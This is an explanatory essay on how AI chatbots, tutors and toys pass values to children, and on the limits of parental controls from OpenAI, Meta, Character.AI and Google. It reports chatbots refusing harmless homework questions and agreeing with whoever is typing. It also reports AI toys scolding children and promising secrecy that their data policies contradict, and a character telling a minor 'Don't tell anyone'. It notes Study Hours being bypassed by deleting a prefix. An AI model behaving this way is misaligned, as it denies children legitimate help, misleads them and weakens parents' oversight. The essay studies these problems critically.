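Questionnaire results are rather different. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek R1 a 40-item questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Each item describes a person, and the respondent rates their similarity to that person from 1 to 6. All three chatbots gave their highest ratings to items about caring for others and about concerns such as justice and nature.

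DeepSeek gave lower ratings than the other two to power and achievement, which Segerer links to Chinese collectivism. The difference may instead come from how each company wants its chatbot to describe itself. In explaining its ratings, DeepSeek tended to say that, as an AI, it had no ambitions, while Gemini treated being useful as a sort of success and rated one item about success "a little like me".

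Segerer also found no difference between the chatbots' ratings for openness to change, which includes independence, and for conservation, which includes tradition and conformity. But in the advice audit, DeepSeek-V3 rated the replies about 4.5 out of 5 for promoting autonomy. Both results could be right, because Segerer's openness items also cover excitement and pleasure, which a chatbot may deny wanting. A chatbot's description of itself is also a poor guide to what it would tell a girl arguing with her mother.

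A chatbot can also predict what most people in a country believe and still advise against it. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict national attitudes to issues such as abortion and drinking alcohol. GPT-4o and some other recent models did much better than older ones, but Llama 3.3 70B's judgements had a correlation of only 0.04 with the World Values Survey. This is a little worrying because Llama was one of the two judges in the advice audit, although scoring advice is a different task.

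### Taking the child's side

In most of the audit's dilemmas, the users make clear what they want. The student has a "real passion" for something else, and the wife doesn't want to give up her career. Most of the dilemmas lean towards the individualist choice before the chatbot answers, although Jeripity Venkata considers them symmetrical. A chatbot that usually agrees with users would therefore seem individualist even if it had no general preference for individual freedom.

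Suppose a chatbot's advice about a quarrel between a daughter and her mother depends on two things: a lean *L* towards the daughter's freedom, whoever is asking, and a tendency *A* to agree with whoever is typing. On the audit's scale, the reply scores

3 + *L* + *A* when the daughter asks, and

3 + *L* − *A* when the mother asks.

The audit asked about the arranged marriage only in the role of the person whose marriage it was. The average reply scored about 4.2, so *L* + *A* was about 1.2, and either *L* or *A* alone could account for all of that. A researcher could separate them by also asking in the role of the mother. If that reply scored 3.4, *L* would be 0.8 and *A* would be 0.4.

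Agreement doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In the dilemma about the manager, the employee is certain that the manager is wrong, yet the average reply scored only about 3.1. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the chatbots may have learned from a great deal of cautious career advice. They may also have learned from equally one-sided advice about families, much of it from therapists and relationship forums.

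The difference between *L* and *A* matters a great deal to parents. A chatbot with a strong lean towards freedom would encourage almost any child to question their parents' rules. An agreeable chatbot without that lean might tell a 14-year-old who resents going to church that his feelings are valid and his parents should listen to him. It might say much the same to a 14-year-old who wants to become an observant Muslim against the wishes of her atheist parents, leaving both children more certain that they were right.

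An agreeable chatbot can mislead a child without saying anything false, because it has only the child's account. A girl may write that her mother "won't let me see my friends" and leave out that one of them was caught driving drunk. Her grandmother would probably know to ask what had happened. If the chatbot offers sympathy every evening, the girl may also come to expect it as the normal response to a complaint. Common Sense Media warns that companions that always agree can make real relationships seem difficult. The warning seems plausible, but it does not report a measured effect.

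Agreeableness also complicates the calculation of how traits are transmitted, because how often the AI shows a family's trait (*a*) then depends on the child. It will be high for a daughter who shares her parents' faith and low for her brother who has begun to doubt it, so the same product could help the parents pass on their faith to one child and hinder them with the other.

### Juliet's homework

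A tutor can convey values without giving advice. Suppose a 13-year-old asks for help with an essay on whether Juliet was wrong to disobey her father, who has ordered her to marry Paris. One tutor might focus on Juliet's courage and her father's threats. Another might explain what fathers expected of daughters in Shakespeare's time, and point out that Juliet hides her marriage to Romeo from parents who think they are securing her future. Both answers could be accurate, but pupils might learn different things about obedience from them.

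Even a tutor that only asks questions can express values through the questions it chooses. "How do you think Juliet felt?" draws attention to her wishes, and "What did Juliet owe her family?" to her duties. Feedback may have more influence. If the tutor praises an essay that defends Juliet but asks for more evidence in one that defends her father, pupils will soon notice that defending Juliet takes less work.

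History and civics raise the same problem. If a pupil asks why the British Empire ended, the answer could begin with the campaigns of colonised people or with Britain's debts after the Second World War. Both belong in a good answer, but their order and length affect whether it looks as if colonised people won independence or Britain granted it. An answer about what makes a good citizen might mention voting, obeying the law, military service or peaceful protest, and a short answer will have to leave something out.

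The audits of personal advice don't cover homework, so they can't show which values tutors favor. The World Values Survey could help here as well. It asks people to choose up to five of 11 qualities that children can learn at home, including independence, obedience, religious faith, imagination and good manners. Researchers could ask several tutors for help with an essay on what children should learn at home, repeat the request a few hundred times, and count how often each quality appears. Asking for the same essay in different languages would show whether a tutor makes different choices for pupils in Seoul and São Paulo.

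### Toys with a political line

The clearest examples of machines telling children what to believe about politics come from toys. In December 2025, NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* reported on tests of five AI toys sold to Americans. One was Miiloo, a plush toy with a high-pitched child's voice, which the Chinese company Miriat advertises for children three and older. When reporters asked whether Taiwan was a country, Miiloo repeatedly lowered its voice and answered that Taiwan was "an inalienable part of China". When they asked why Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh, a comparison that China censors, it called the remark "extremely inappropriate and disrespectful".

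The second answer may teach a small child more than the first. Few three-year-olds care about Taiwan's legal status, but they understand being scolded, and the second answer teaches them that joking about a leader is naughty. Miiloo also told the reporters how to light a match and sharpen a knife, so whoever configured the toy seems to have restricted jokes about Xi more carefully than dangerous instructions.

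Miriat didn't respond to NBC News, so it isn't clear whether these answers came from the underlying model, Miriat's instructions or a separate filter. The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, notes that some Chinese toys run on DeepSeek, but that doesn't show that Miiloo does. Packaging that names an American model doesn't help parents much either. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny's packaging says it uses ChatGPT, but OpenAI told NBC News that Alilo isn't a customer.

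China Media Project's *I think Xi Jinping is autocratic and self-serving* describes what appear to be leaked records of a manufacturer's tests of Talking Tom, a Chinese toy cat. Marc Hofer, a newsletter writer, supplied the records. Testers asked the toy hundreds of questions. Most were ordinary, such as how to spell "elephant", but they also asked repeatedly whether Xi was an autocrat. In one reply, the toy said that this was completely wrong, listed Xi's achievements and suggested talking about something happier. It did not answer a question about Tiananmen. When a tester mentioned Taiwanese separatists, the language model generated a reply but the toy never spoke it, which suggests that a filter between the two blocked it.

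The company had reason to check, because the toy probably uses a model that its developer had filed with China's internet regulator, whose safety standards prioritize "core socialist values". So in this case the manufacturer was applying values that a government chose, and many Chinese parents may not object. An American family that buys Miiloo on Amazon gets a similar political line without choosing it or voting for it.

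No answer about Taiwan would satisfy every parent, and a toy that called it an independent country would also be taking a side. A toy for three-year-olds could reasonably say that people disagree and that this is a good question for a grown-up, but it shouldn't scold the child for asking.

Toys also express values unrelated to politics. NBC News found that Miko 3, a small robot, gives children digital gems for turning it on or completing tasks. The consumer group PIRG reported that Miko promised not to tell anyone what a child shared with it, although the privacy policy lets the company collect children's conversations and share their data with other companies. A parent who teaches children to keep promises might object to this more than to what a toy says about Taiwan.

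### Asking as a child

Researchers sometimes pose as children to test AI systems. The watchdog researchers who posed as 13-year-olds in 2025 were looking for dangerous advice, and most tests of toys had the same aim. Common Sense Media (2026) judged 27% of the AI toy responses it tested unsuitable for children because of content such as self-harm and drugs. Such tests can show that a toy is unsafe without showing whether it favours obedience or independence.

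The advice audit has the opposite limitation. It covers family duty in detail, but its users either have careers, spouses or university places or give no age, so its results may not carry over to children. OpenAI's Under-18 Principles encourage teenagers to turn to trusted adults, so a chatbot might favour parents more than the audit suggests when its system identifies the user as a teenager. Otherwise, it may give a 12-year-old the same advice as a university student.

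Some of the dilemmas would be easy to adapt for children. The degree someone hates could become an instrument a child hates, and the eldest child's job abroad could become a place on a football team that trains when a girl has to look after her younger brothers. A 14-year-old whose parents won't let him see a counsellor is a harder case, because obeying them could harm him. The arranged marriage dilemma shouldn't be adapted as a test of cultural bias, because a 15-year-old who asks about an arranged marriage may need help to escape it.

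The researchers should ask each question as a nine-year-old, a 13-year-old, a 17-year-old and a parent, in several languages. They should use human judges from each country, including some parents. They could then see whether *L*, the lean towards the child's freedom, increases with the child's age. People who think children should have more say as they become more capable would want it to. If *L* were the same at nine as at 17, the chatbot would support a nine-year-old's freedom to choose a bedtime about as strongly as a 17-year-old's freedom to leave home.

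## What parental controls let parents change

Companies designed parental controls mainly to prevent suicide and other serious harm, though a mother may also look for a setting that stops a chatbot from repeatedly taking her daughter's side. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its characters. Briefly's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports that a California family sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. His mother complained that ChatGPT knew he was suicidal and "doesn't do anything", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. That September, the Federal Trade Commission began asking several companies how they protected children.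 OpenAI consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware and released parental controls on 29 September 2025.

### Linking two accounts

A parent starts by inviting the teenager to link accounts, and nothing changes until the teenager accepts. A teenager can also invite a parent. Either can end the link at any time without the other's permission, but ChatGPT notifies the parent if the teenager ends it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). How freely a teenager agrees to the link depends on the family. For example, a 13-year-old whose father pays for her phone may not feel able to refuse.

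Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. In a family with a Hindu mother and an atheist father, only the parent who links first can change the settings and receive alerts.

At the launch in 2025, linking automatically reduced graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. The parent could remove these limits but the teenager couldn't. The parent could also:

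- set quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT;
- turn off voice conversations;
- turn off image generation;
- turn off memory, so that ChatGPT doesn't save details and use them in later chats;
- stop OpenAI from training its models on the teenager's conversations.

The memory setting is the parental control most relevant to values. If a girl has complained to ChatGPT about her mother, turning memory off should keep those complaints from affecting later advice, but that advice also wouldn't take into account that she has since forgiven her mother.

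The alerts work separately from these settings. Software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it finds. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification. OpenAI expected some false alarms but thought they were better than not alerting parents. The alert describes the type of concern but doesn't include the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff won't give parents the transcript if they ask for it.

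### What OpenAI added in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI began alerting parents when it banned a linked teenager's account for violent activity. It said it didn't intend these alerts to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (OpenAI, 2026) presents this narrow scope as a way to tell parents about something serious while respecting the teenager's privacy. OpenAI added alerts about disordered eating in August. More recently it has begun introducing alerts for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends an account over a serious concern about violence. People review concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before an alert goes out, but OpenAI says alerts about violence may follow a different process.

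The other additions concern homework. Since July, parents have been able to make new chats start in Study Mode. In August OpenAI added Study Hours, which let parents set this on a schedule, such as from four to six on school days.

OpenAI's help page now lists 11 settings, eight of which are on by default. One of the eight lets the company use a teenager's conversations to improve its models. Quiet hours, Study Mode and Study Hours are off by default, so a parent who links the accounts and changes nothing mostly gets the alerts. All the controls end when ChatGPT identifies the teenager as 18.

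### Meta, Character.AI and Google

Meta planned to give parents more information than OpenAI does. In October 2025, it announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, block particular characters, and see which topics their teenagers discussed (Mosseri and Wang, 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*). Parents would not be able to turn off Meta's general AI assistant (Ortutay, 2025, *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*). Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Ortutay that Meta's announcements that week were about reassuring parents and "forestalling legislation that Meta doesn't want to see".

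Meta then withdrew the characters from teenagers before parents could use the controls, saying in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access worldwide while it built a new version. In April it released the topic reports, but only for the assistant. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* explains that parents who supervise a teenager's account can see the topics the teenager has asked about in the past seven days, including those the assistant refused to discuss.

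Character.AI also barred users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters instead of letting parents adjust the chats. The ban took effect in late November 2025 and left other features, such as interactive stories, available. A mother who thought her 17-year-old benefited from the chats could not restore them.

Google lets parents of children under 13 switch Gemini off through Family Link, and said it would tell them when their child first used it. The switch is easy for parents to understand, but it doesn't let them allow help with fractions while blocking advice about friendships. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute lists the under-13 version of Gemini as high risk.

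ChatGPT and Meta AI have the most detailed controls, and they divide power between parents, teenagers and companies in different ways.

| Power | ChatGPT, ages 13–17 | Meta AI, supervised teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Block it | Parents, during quiet hours | Parents can limit time in the whole app but can't remove the assistant; Meta has blocked AI characters |
| See what a teenager asks | Parents see no messages or topics | Parents see up to 10 broad topics from the past week, but no messages; teenagers see the same list |
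| Be alerted | Parents, about self-harm, disordered eating and some violence | Parents, once Meta finishes the suicide and self-harm alerts it announced |
| Shape answers | Mostly OpenAI; parents can loosen one content filter and turn on Study Mode; teenagers can choose the tone | Mostly Meta, which takes films rated for ages 13 and over as a guide |

### Do the controls work?

The Family Online Safety Institute, an American non-profit, tested the first version of OpenAI's parental controls in November 2025 with a simulated teenager's account. Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* reports problems with age checks, delays before settings took effect, risky content and purchases inside chats. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* sensibly warns that this test can't show how the current product performs. However, OpenAI says a changed setting may apply only to new conversations,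 so some delay remains.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, January 2026) is a more systematic audit that covers seven categories of risk. The researchers had an AI model write questions a child might ask, then refined the questions automatically. People put these questions to ChatGPT from a child's account with parental controls on, while the researchers watched the linked parent's inbox.

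The parent got some alerts about physical harm, fewer about pornography and health, and none about privacy violations, fraud, hate speech or malware. ChatGPT rarely gave unsuitable answers in any category, and it did better than two of OpenAI's older models. But it also refused harmless questions about anatomy homework, historical texts that quoted slurs, and how to avoid being hacked, and the parent heard nothing about these refusals.

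The missing alerts don't necessarily mean the controls failed. At launch, OpenAI had promised alerts only about possible self-harm, so not sending one about fraud was consistent with its published policy. The audit also doesn't show whether an alert failed to arrive because of a policy, a cautious threshold or an email problem. Nobody compared the AI-written questions with how real children write, and another OpenAI model did most of the judging, although people checked some of its decisions.

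The blocked questions matter more for a child's values. A boy writing about segregation needs to read what segregationists said, and a filter that reacts to their slurs may keep him from understanding how cruel they were. His parents can turn off one of ChatGPT's content filters, which might help, but they have no reason to try if they don't know ChatGPT refused him.

OpenAI's later alerts about eating disorders and violence filled some gaps, but they don't specifically cover the four categories in which Ersoz and colleagues found no alerts. OpenAI also still doesn't tell parents about harmless questions that ChatGPT blocks. The researchers suggested giving parents summaries of those questions, which would help the boy with the history essay but could reveal to another boy's parents that he had asked about puberty.

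Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026, reports tests of the alerts that OpenAI promised. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts for imaginary teenagers, linked each one to a parent, and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for anywhere from a few minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. In separate testing that lasted weeks, the organisation received four alerts. Two came before ChatGPT for Teens launched in August, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of testing on those subjects.

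Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a teenager's statements are. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can start. OpenAI also said that much of the testing may have finished before the controls were fully active, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Common Sense Media then found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer.

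Neither explanation is fully convincing. OpenAI's doesn't cover the accounts that had been linked for long enough. But accounts with weeks of history had presumably also been linked for weeks, and four alerts are too few to show whether the history or the time linked made the difference. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* also acknowledges that the institute behind the test takes money from some of the companies whose products it evaluates. Under either explanation, a parent who links accounts out of fear for a child shouldn't count on getting an alert that same night.

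### How many families use them

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the number of linked accounts, which Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky asked for when ChatGPT for Teens launched. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, they argue from experience with social media that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't adopt them.

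In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026), more than 180,000 teenagers used Study Mode in one week, compared with nearly 1.2 million who used interactive visualisations for maths and science. The Study Mode figure includes teenagers who chose it themselves, so it doesn't show how many parents turned it on. News coverage of the report doesn't mention linked accounts.

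Meta's figure is no more useful. Meta says that the number of American teenagers under supervision more than doubled in a year, but it doesn't give the number, so readers can't tell whether the share under supervision started closer to 2% or 30%.

Some parents can't use the controls because they don't know their teenager uses chatbots. About three in ten American parents aren't sure whether their teenager uses them, and another 18% believe their teenager doesn't, according to Pew Research Center's *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (2026). Parents in households earning less than $30,000 a year are also less likely than those in higher-income households to have talked to their teenagers about chatbots (43% against 56%). If account linking follows the same pattern, the controls will help poorer families least.

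Teenagers can also avoid the controls by using ChatGPT without logging in, or by opening a second account with an adult's date of birth. OpenAI's age-prediction system is supposed to detect teenagers using adult accounts. But in Common Sense Media's tests over many days, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even after testers told ChatGPT they were 13. A parent might therefore set up controls on an account that her son uses only for chemistry, while he has his other conversations outside those controls.

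### Controlling use and controlling values

Parental controls mostly govern whether a child can use a chatbot, when, with which features, on which subjects, and when a parent is notified, rather than the values in its answers. A father who wants ChatGPT to treat caring for grandparents as a duty can set quiet hours, but outside those hours his daughter will still get OpenAI's usual advice about her grandparents.

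None of ChatGPT's 11 parental control settings lets a parent specify a moral or religious outlook, and neither do the controls Meta describes. No mainstream chatbot appears to offer such a setting.

Two ChatGPT settings come close to letting parents choose the values it teaches. The content filter covers extreme beauty ideals, which are partly a matter of values, but parents can only keep OpenAI's version or turn it off. Study Mode favours effort over quick answers, and parents who value that can turn it on. ChatGPT has no similar setting for parents who care more about modesty, patriotism or keeping the Sabbath.

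Teenagers can adjust the chatbot's manner, but their parents can't. Torney and Radesky found that a teenager with a linked account could make ChatGPT friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, young people felt closer to a chatbot that claimed to care about them, so a teenager's choice of manner may affect how much the chatbot influences her.

Parents have some workarounds. If her son let her, a mother could add instructions to his ChatGPT settings about how it should respond. She could also build a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT, that answers from a Sikh perspective. However, her son could delete the instructions or open an ordinary chat, because these features give parents no special authority. A religious app such as Text with Jesus is easier to set up, but he could ignore that too.

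Controls on use and controls on values change different terms in the transmission formula. Quiet hours can reduce *w*, the AI's share of outside influence. A setting for values would change *a*, how often the AI shows the family's trait.

For the family with less influence in the invented example, the formula gives these results if the parents could do one of three things and nothing else changed:

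| What the parents do | AI's share of influence (*w*) | How often the AI shows the trait (*a*) | Child's chance of taking on the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| Halve the AI's influence | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Block the AI completely | 0 | – | 0.44 |
| Make the AI always show the trait | 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 |

Blocking the AI can at best return these parents to where they were without it, but a chatbot set to always take their side would greatly strengthen their influence. That is why some parents would want such a setting, and why people who worry about the child's own judgement would oppose it. The last row probably exaggerates the effect, because the formula assumes that a child copies a machine as readily as a person and never notices that her father has been instructing it.

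Blocking the chatbot could backfire for parents in a small religious minority whose faith it supports more than their neighbours do. Parents need to know what the chatbot tells their child before they can decide whether to restrict it, but none of the controls shows them this.

### Why an instruction might not last

Suppose OpenAI added a box where a father could write, "Answer questions about religion as a faithful Catholic would." ChatGPT might follow the instruction closely at first and less closely an hour later.

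A language model bases each reply on the text it is given, which would include OpenAI's instructions, the father's instruction, anything ChatGPT remembered about his daughter, and the conversation so far. Counting only the father's note and the conversation, a 50-word note makes up half of the text when his daughter asks a 50-word question, and about 1% after 5,000 words of conversation. The father's influence wouldn't shrink nearly that fast, because models don't weigh text by counting words and developers train them to give instructions priority. But his daughter's doubts and the chatbot's sympathetic replies would fill more and more of the text. Each sympathetic reply gives the model an example to continue, and its tendency to agree with users also encourages such replies.

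The instruction is also vague. If the girl writes, "I don't believe any of this, so just be honest with me", a faithful Catholic might argue with her, comfort her or send her to a priest. The model has to choose, and it may choose whichever seems kindest to her. If memory is on, the next conversation may also start with a stored note that she doesn't believe.

Nobody can test how long such a setting would keep working until a company offers one, but developers' own rules seem to weaken in a similar way. OpenAI has admitted that its safety measures become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*. One father's sentence about Catholicism would probably weaken sooner, because OpenAI trains its models to follow its own rules but wouldn't train them to follow his.

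Study Hours are the closest thing parents have to an instruction about how ChatGPT should answer, and they proved easy to bypass. The setting adds "@study" to the start of a teenager's messages. When Common Sense Media's testers deleted the prefix once at the start of a chat, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it. Even with Study Hours on, 43% of responses to a 13-year-old's account included a pop-up with the option "Show me the answer". OpenAI describes the pop-up's choices as giving teenagers agency over how they learn, and accurately states on its help page that Study Hours only determine how chats start. Still, "help her learn this and don't do it for her" is a much simpler instruction than "answer as a faithful Catholic would".

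A company could build a stronger version by repeating the parent's instruction before every reply, where the teenager couldn't edit it, and having a second model check the answers. Even an imperfect version could have a large effect. If the chatbot showed the family's trait in half of the child's conversations and at its usual 10% rate in the rest, *a* would be 0.55 and the child's chance of taking on the trait would be 0.54, well above what blocking achieves. Such a setting could therefore be useful despite drift, but companies have reason not to promise parents that it will hold, since the chatbot may drop their view in the long, unhappy conversations they care about most.

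### A teenager who needs help with home

Every control that tells parents more about a child's conversations makes the chatbot less useful to a child whose problem is her parents. If a child asks, "My parents make me go to services. Do I have to believe it?", her parents would see nothing on a linked ChatGPT account, but on a supervised Meta account they would probably see "Spirituality" in that week's list of topics.

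Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* describes the list as a way to start conversations and suggests that parents look at it with their teenager. The categories are deliberately broad. "Relationships", for example, covers friendships, families, couples and "self-identity", so a boy who asks how to cheer up a friend produces the same entry as a boy who asks whether he is gay. This gives the second boy some privacy, but it may also lead the first boy's parents to suspect something that isn't true.

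Seeing "Spirituality" on the list might lead to a good talk in a relaxed family, but to an interrogation in one that punishes doubt. The teenager can see the same list, so she knows what her parents will see if she asks a question, and she may well decide not to ask. Nobody seems to have measured how many teenagers stay silent for this reason, and the chatbot's records wouldn't show it.

ChatGPT's narrower alerts keep ordinary doubts more private, but they can still reach the wrong person. One of the teenagers Common Sense Media invented for its tests was a suicidal 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father and feared what he would do if ChatGPT contacted him. The testers counted the lack of an alert as a failure, as they did for the other teenagers. But if her father had been the linked parent, a quick alert could have put her in more danger. OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page what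 its reviewers do when the parent seems to be the threat.

Such a girl could unlink the accounts before asking for help, but ChatGPT would notify her father that she had. If she leaves them linked, she has to guess which sentence might trigger an alert. She also can't rely on the chatbot to refer her to someone else. In tests after the August launch, it failed to suggest a crisis line, a professional or any medical help in more than a quarter of the cases where psychiatrists thought it should.

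Turning the alerts off for everyone would be a mistake, because most parents who learn that their child is suicidal will try to help. Common Sense Media says some mental-health apps for teenagers phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure, which would be the right response for many families.

OpenAI already offers users aged 18 or over a better arrangement, Trusted Contact, which lets them choose someone ChatGPT may notify about a serious risk of suicide. A 17-year-old can't use it, so any alert goes to the linked parent, or to nobody if no parent is linked. OpenAI could let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, and have its reviewers contact that person when a conversation suggests that the parent is dangerous. Some teenagers would choose badly, and some parents would hate a company calling an aunt before calling them, but this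 would still be safer than sending every alert to the linked parent.

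## What parents and teenagers say they want

Researchers have begun asking parents what they would change in a chatbot's answers. In three recent American interview studies, parents mostly wanted an AI that talks with a child about a bad idea, keeps to the family's standards and tells the parents when something is wrong. Developmental experts in one of the studies were more willing than the parents were to let teenagers explore on their own. The three studies included no interviews with children, so children's wishes have to be pieced together from other research.

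### Rewriting a chatbot's answers

Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, showed 24 parents up to 12 short, AI-written exchanges between a child and a chatbot. The parents had children aged six to 18 and came from around a university campus or from a US-only online panel. For each exchange that worried them, they said why, how they would change the chatbot's answer, and whether they would want to know about the exchange.

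Some of the changes were very specific. Each one in the table comes from a single parent, except the objection to waiting until home.

| What the child asked about | What the chatbot did | What a parent would change |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a site the school blocks | Advised against it and suggested asking staff | Suggest apps that children are allowed to use, and don't mention waiting until home |
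| Opening a door without a key | Refused, citing safety and the law | Say that a locked door is locked for a reason |
| Getting only perfect scores | Offered study tips and said mistakes are normal | Ask what the child is struggling with |
| Using fire or knives while parents watch | Supported learning under supervision | Remove any mention of children using fire |
| Leaving the stove on | Explained the dangers | Replace the word "asphyxiation" |
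| A realistic story in which the child hurts someone | Wrote a story about guilt, without graphic violence | Write no story at all |
| A mean roast for someone at school | Discouraged cruelty and offered a gentle joke | Say that it isn't good to be mean to friends, and refuse |

More parents wanted the chatbot to discuss the request with the child than wanted it to refuse. Nineteen of the 24 parents wanted it to correct the child's understanding, usually by explaining what was wrong with the request. Seventeen wanted it to find out what the child meant or to be more supportive, 16 wanted it to send the child to family or other help, and 14 wanted it to refuse or leave something out.

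Twenty parents worried about what the child might intend, regardless of how the chatbot answered. If a boy asks how to start a small fire in his room without getting caught, his parents still have to deal with his wish to start one, even if the chatbot rightly refuses to tell him.

The parents also disagreed with each other. One wanted the chatbot to tell the child that the door was locked for a reason, while another thought the chatbot seemed broken when it refused without asking for context. Driscoll and colleagues conclude that controls should adapt to the child's age and to how each family wants different conversations handled.

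That seems sensible, but the study was likely to find disagreement because of how it chose the exchanges. The researchers had four other parents rate 66 candidates, and kept realistic ones that worried some of those parents much more than others. A random selection might have produced more agreement.

None of the 12 exchanges was about religion, politics or sexual orientation. When these parents asked for answers in line with family values, they were mostly reacting to questions about rules, danger and kindness. Most families would teach much the same lesson about a cruel joke and differ only over how to word it. The study gives much less evidence of what parents would want if a child asked whether God exists.

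Twenty parents wanted alerts about worrying conversations, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries. Parents of younger children were more likely to ask for transcripts, and some expected to step back later so that a teenager could seek help without constant review, which is close to the role the Convention on the Rights of the Child sets out for parents. Others thought safety should override privacy.

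Asking for a transcript in an interview is easier than reading one every week. Of the 21 parents who said their child had used a chatbot, only 11 said they monitored or adjusted that use.

### Characters with the wrong values

*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Mohi and colleagues, 2025) used eight extracts from 253 logs of real Character.AI chats, donated by 11 Americans aged 13 to 21. The researchers conducted 26 interviews in the United States between May and August 2025. Five were pilots with experts. The main study had eight parents and 13 experts with a background in developmental psychology, who each read up to four extracts. Four of these experts finished only part of the main study.

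Parents judged a conversation partly by what the character treated as normal, even when nothing was explicit. One mother objected to a scene that resembled cheating because she had tried to teach her children to value committed relationships. Another thought a scene looked like a one-night stand, which she didn't want her children to see as acceptable. Parents and experts objected to characters that ignored consent or encouraged secrecy. In one extract, a character told the young user, "Don't tell anyone", and a parent compared this to grooming.

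The two groups parted over what to do about less obvious cases.

| Question | Parents tended to say | Experts tended to say |
|---|---|---|
| When is a conversation risky? | When it mentions suicide or turns romantic, even once | When a worrying subject keeps coming up or takes up more and more time |
| When should parents hear about it? | In a crisis, and also over sex, drugs, bullying or disturbing characters | In a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm |
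| How should the AI handle contested subjects? | Support the family's norms and avoid controversy | Offer several perspectives and help the teenager reflect |

Experts have relevant training on the first question, because clinicians learn to tell a passing remark from a sign of growing danger. Their training helps much less with the third, because it can't show that a teenager ought to question her parents' religion. A parent who wants an AI companion to support the family's norms may understand adolescence well and still disagree with the experts about what a good upbringing is.

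The groups also overlapped, since Yu and colleagues counted parents who were also experts as experts. One of these experts said her neighbour might block AI characters completely while she blocked only some things, and that each choice could suit that family.

The researchers suggest, for example, that experts may welcome an AI that affirms a teenager's same-sex attraction, while more conservative parents may think it harmful. One expert proposed that the AI ask, "What does your family think?", because she worried that contradicting parents directly could put a young person at risk. The question might start a useful conversation for some teenagers, but a boy who already knows what his family thinks and is frightened of it needs a different response.

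Parents and experts were each divided over romantic role play. Twelve participants, seven of them experts, thought it could be acceptable for minors under some conditions. Six others, four of them parents, thought it was never acceptable. These figures add up to nine parents, but the study had only eight, so they are only a rough guide. Both groups firmly opposed sexually explicit conversations with anyone under 18.

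Participants wanted film-style ratings and cards that disclose a character's age, values and likely behaviour. They also wanted settings with concrete examples, so that a parent could allow flirting and hand-holding but nothing further. One expert disliked flat refusals and suggested that a romantic scene with the fictional hero Percy Jackson could end with him buttoning his shirt and leaving.

The cards would be especially useful because parents could see, before a child talks to a character, which values it is supposed to model. Adjustable settings are harder to get right. Yu and colleagues recommend "negotiated safety", in which families tailor the limits while respecting the teenager's autonomy. But if a father sets the companion to discourage his daughter from dating girls, and she wants to talk about a girl she likes, the companion can't fully respect both of them.

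### An AI that joins in a child's game

*Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 10 American parents of children aged four to 15 about a hypothetical chatbot that would join in make-believe. Five were generally against it. Three wanted to play alongside the child and the AI, and two wanted to find out how it worked first.

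Nine of the 10 parents feared that an AI playmate could weaken a child's relationships with people, especially if the child became attached to it. One father complained that children would never have a conflict with a robot that did whatever they said. Another parent thought a designer could solve this by having the AI disagree with a child in a healthy way, so the child could practise.

The parents wanted the child to lead the game. One said boredom was important because it pushes children to invent new worlds, so an AI that helpfully filled every pause with a story would do harm. Half the parents also hoped AI could make it easier for them to join in. Several found pretend play exhausting, and one felt guilty at the thought of leaving it to a machine.

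Some of the parents' preferences were too specific for any company to guess. One parent, who doesn't let her daughter say even made-up swear words, wanted the AI character to be a child rather than a grown woman like Barbie. Another preferred a responsible adult, and a third would let children design the character. One wanted an alert if a child seemed unhappy or overwhelmingly happy during the game.

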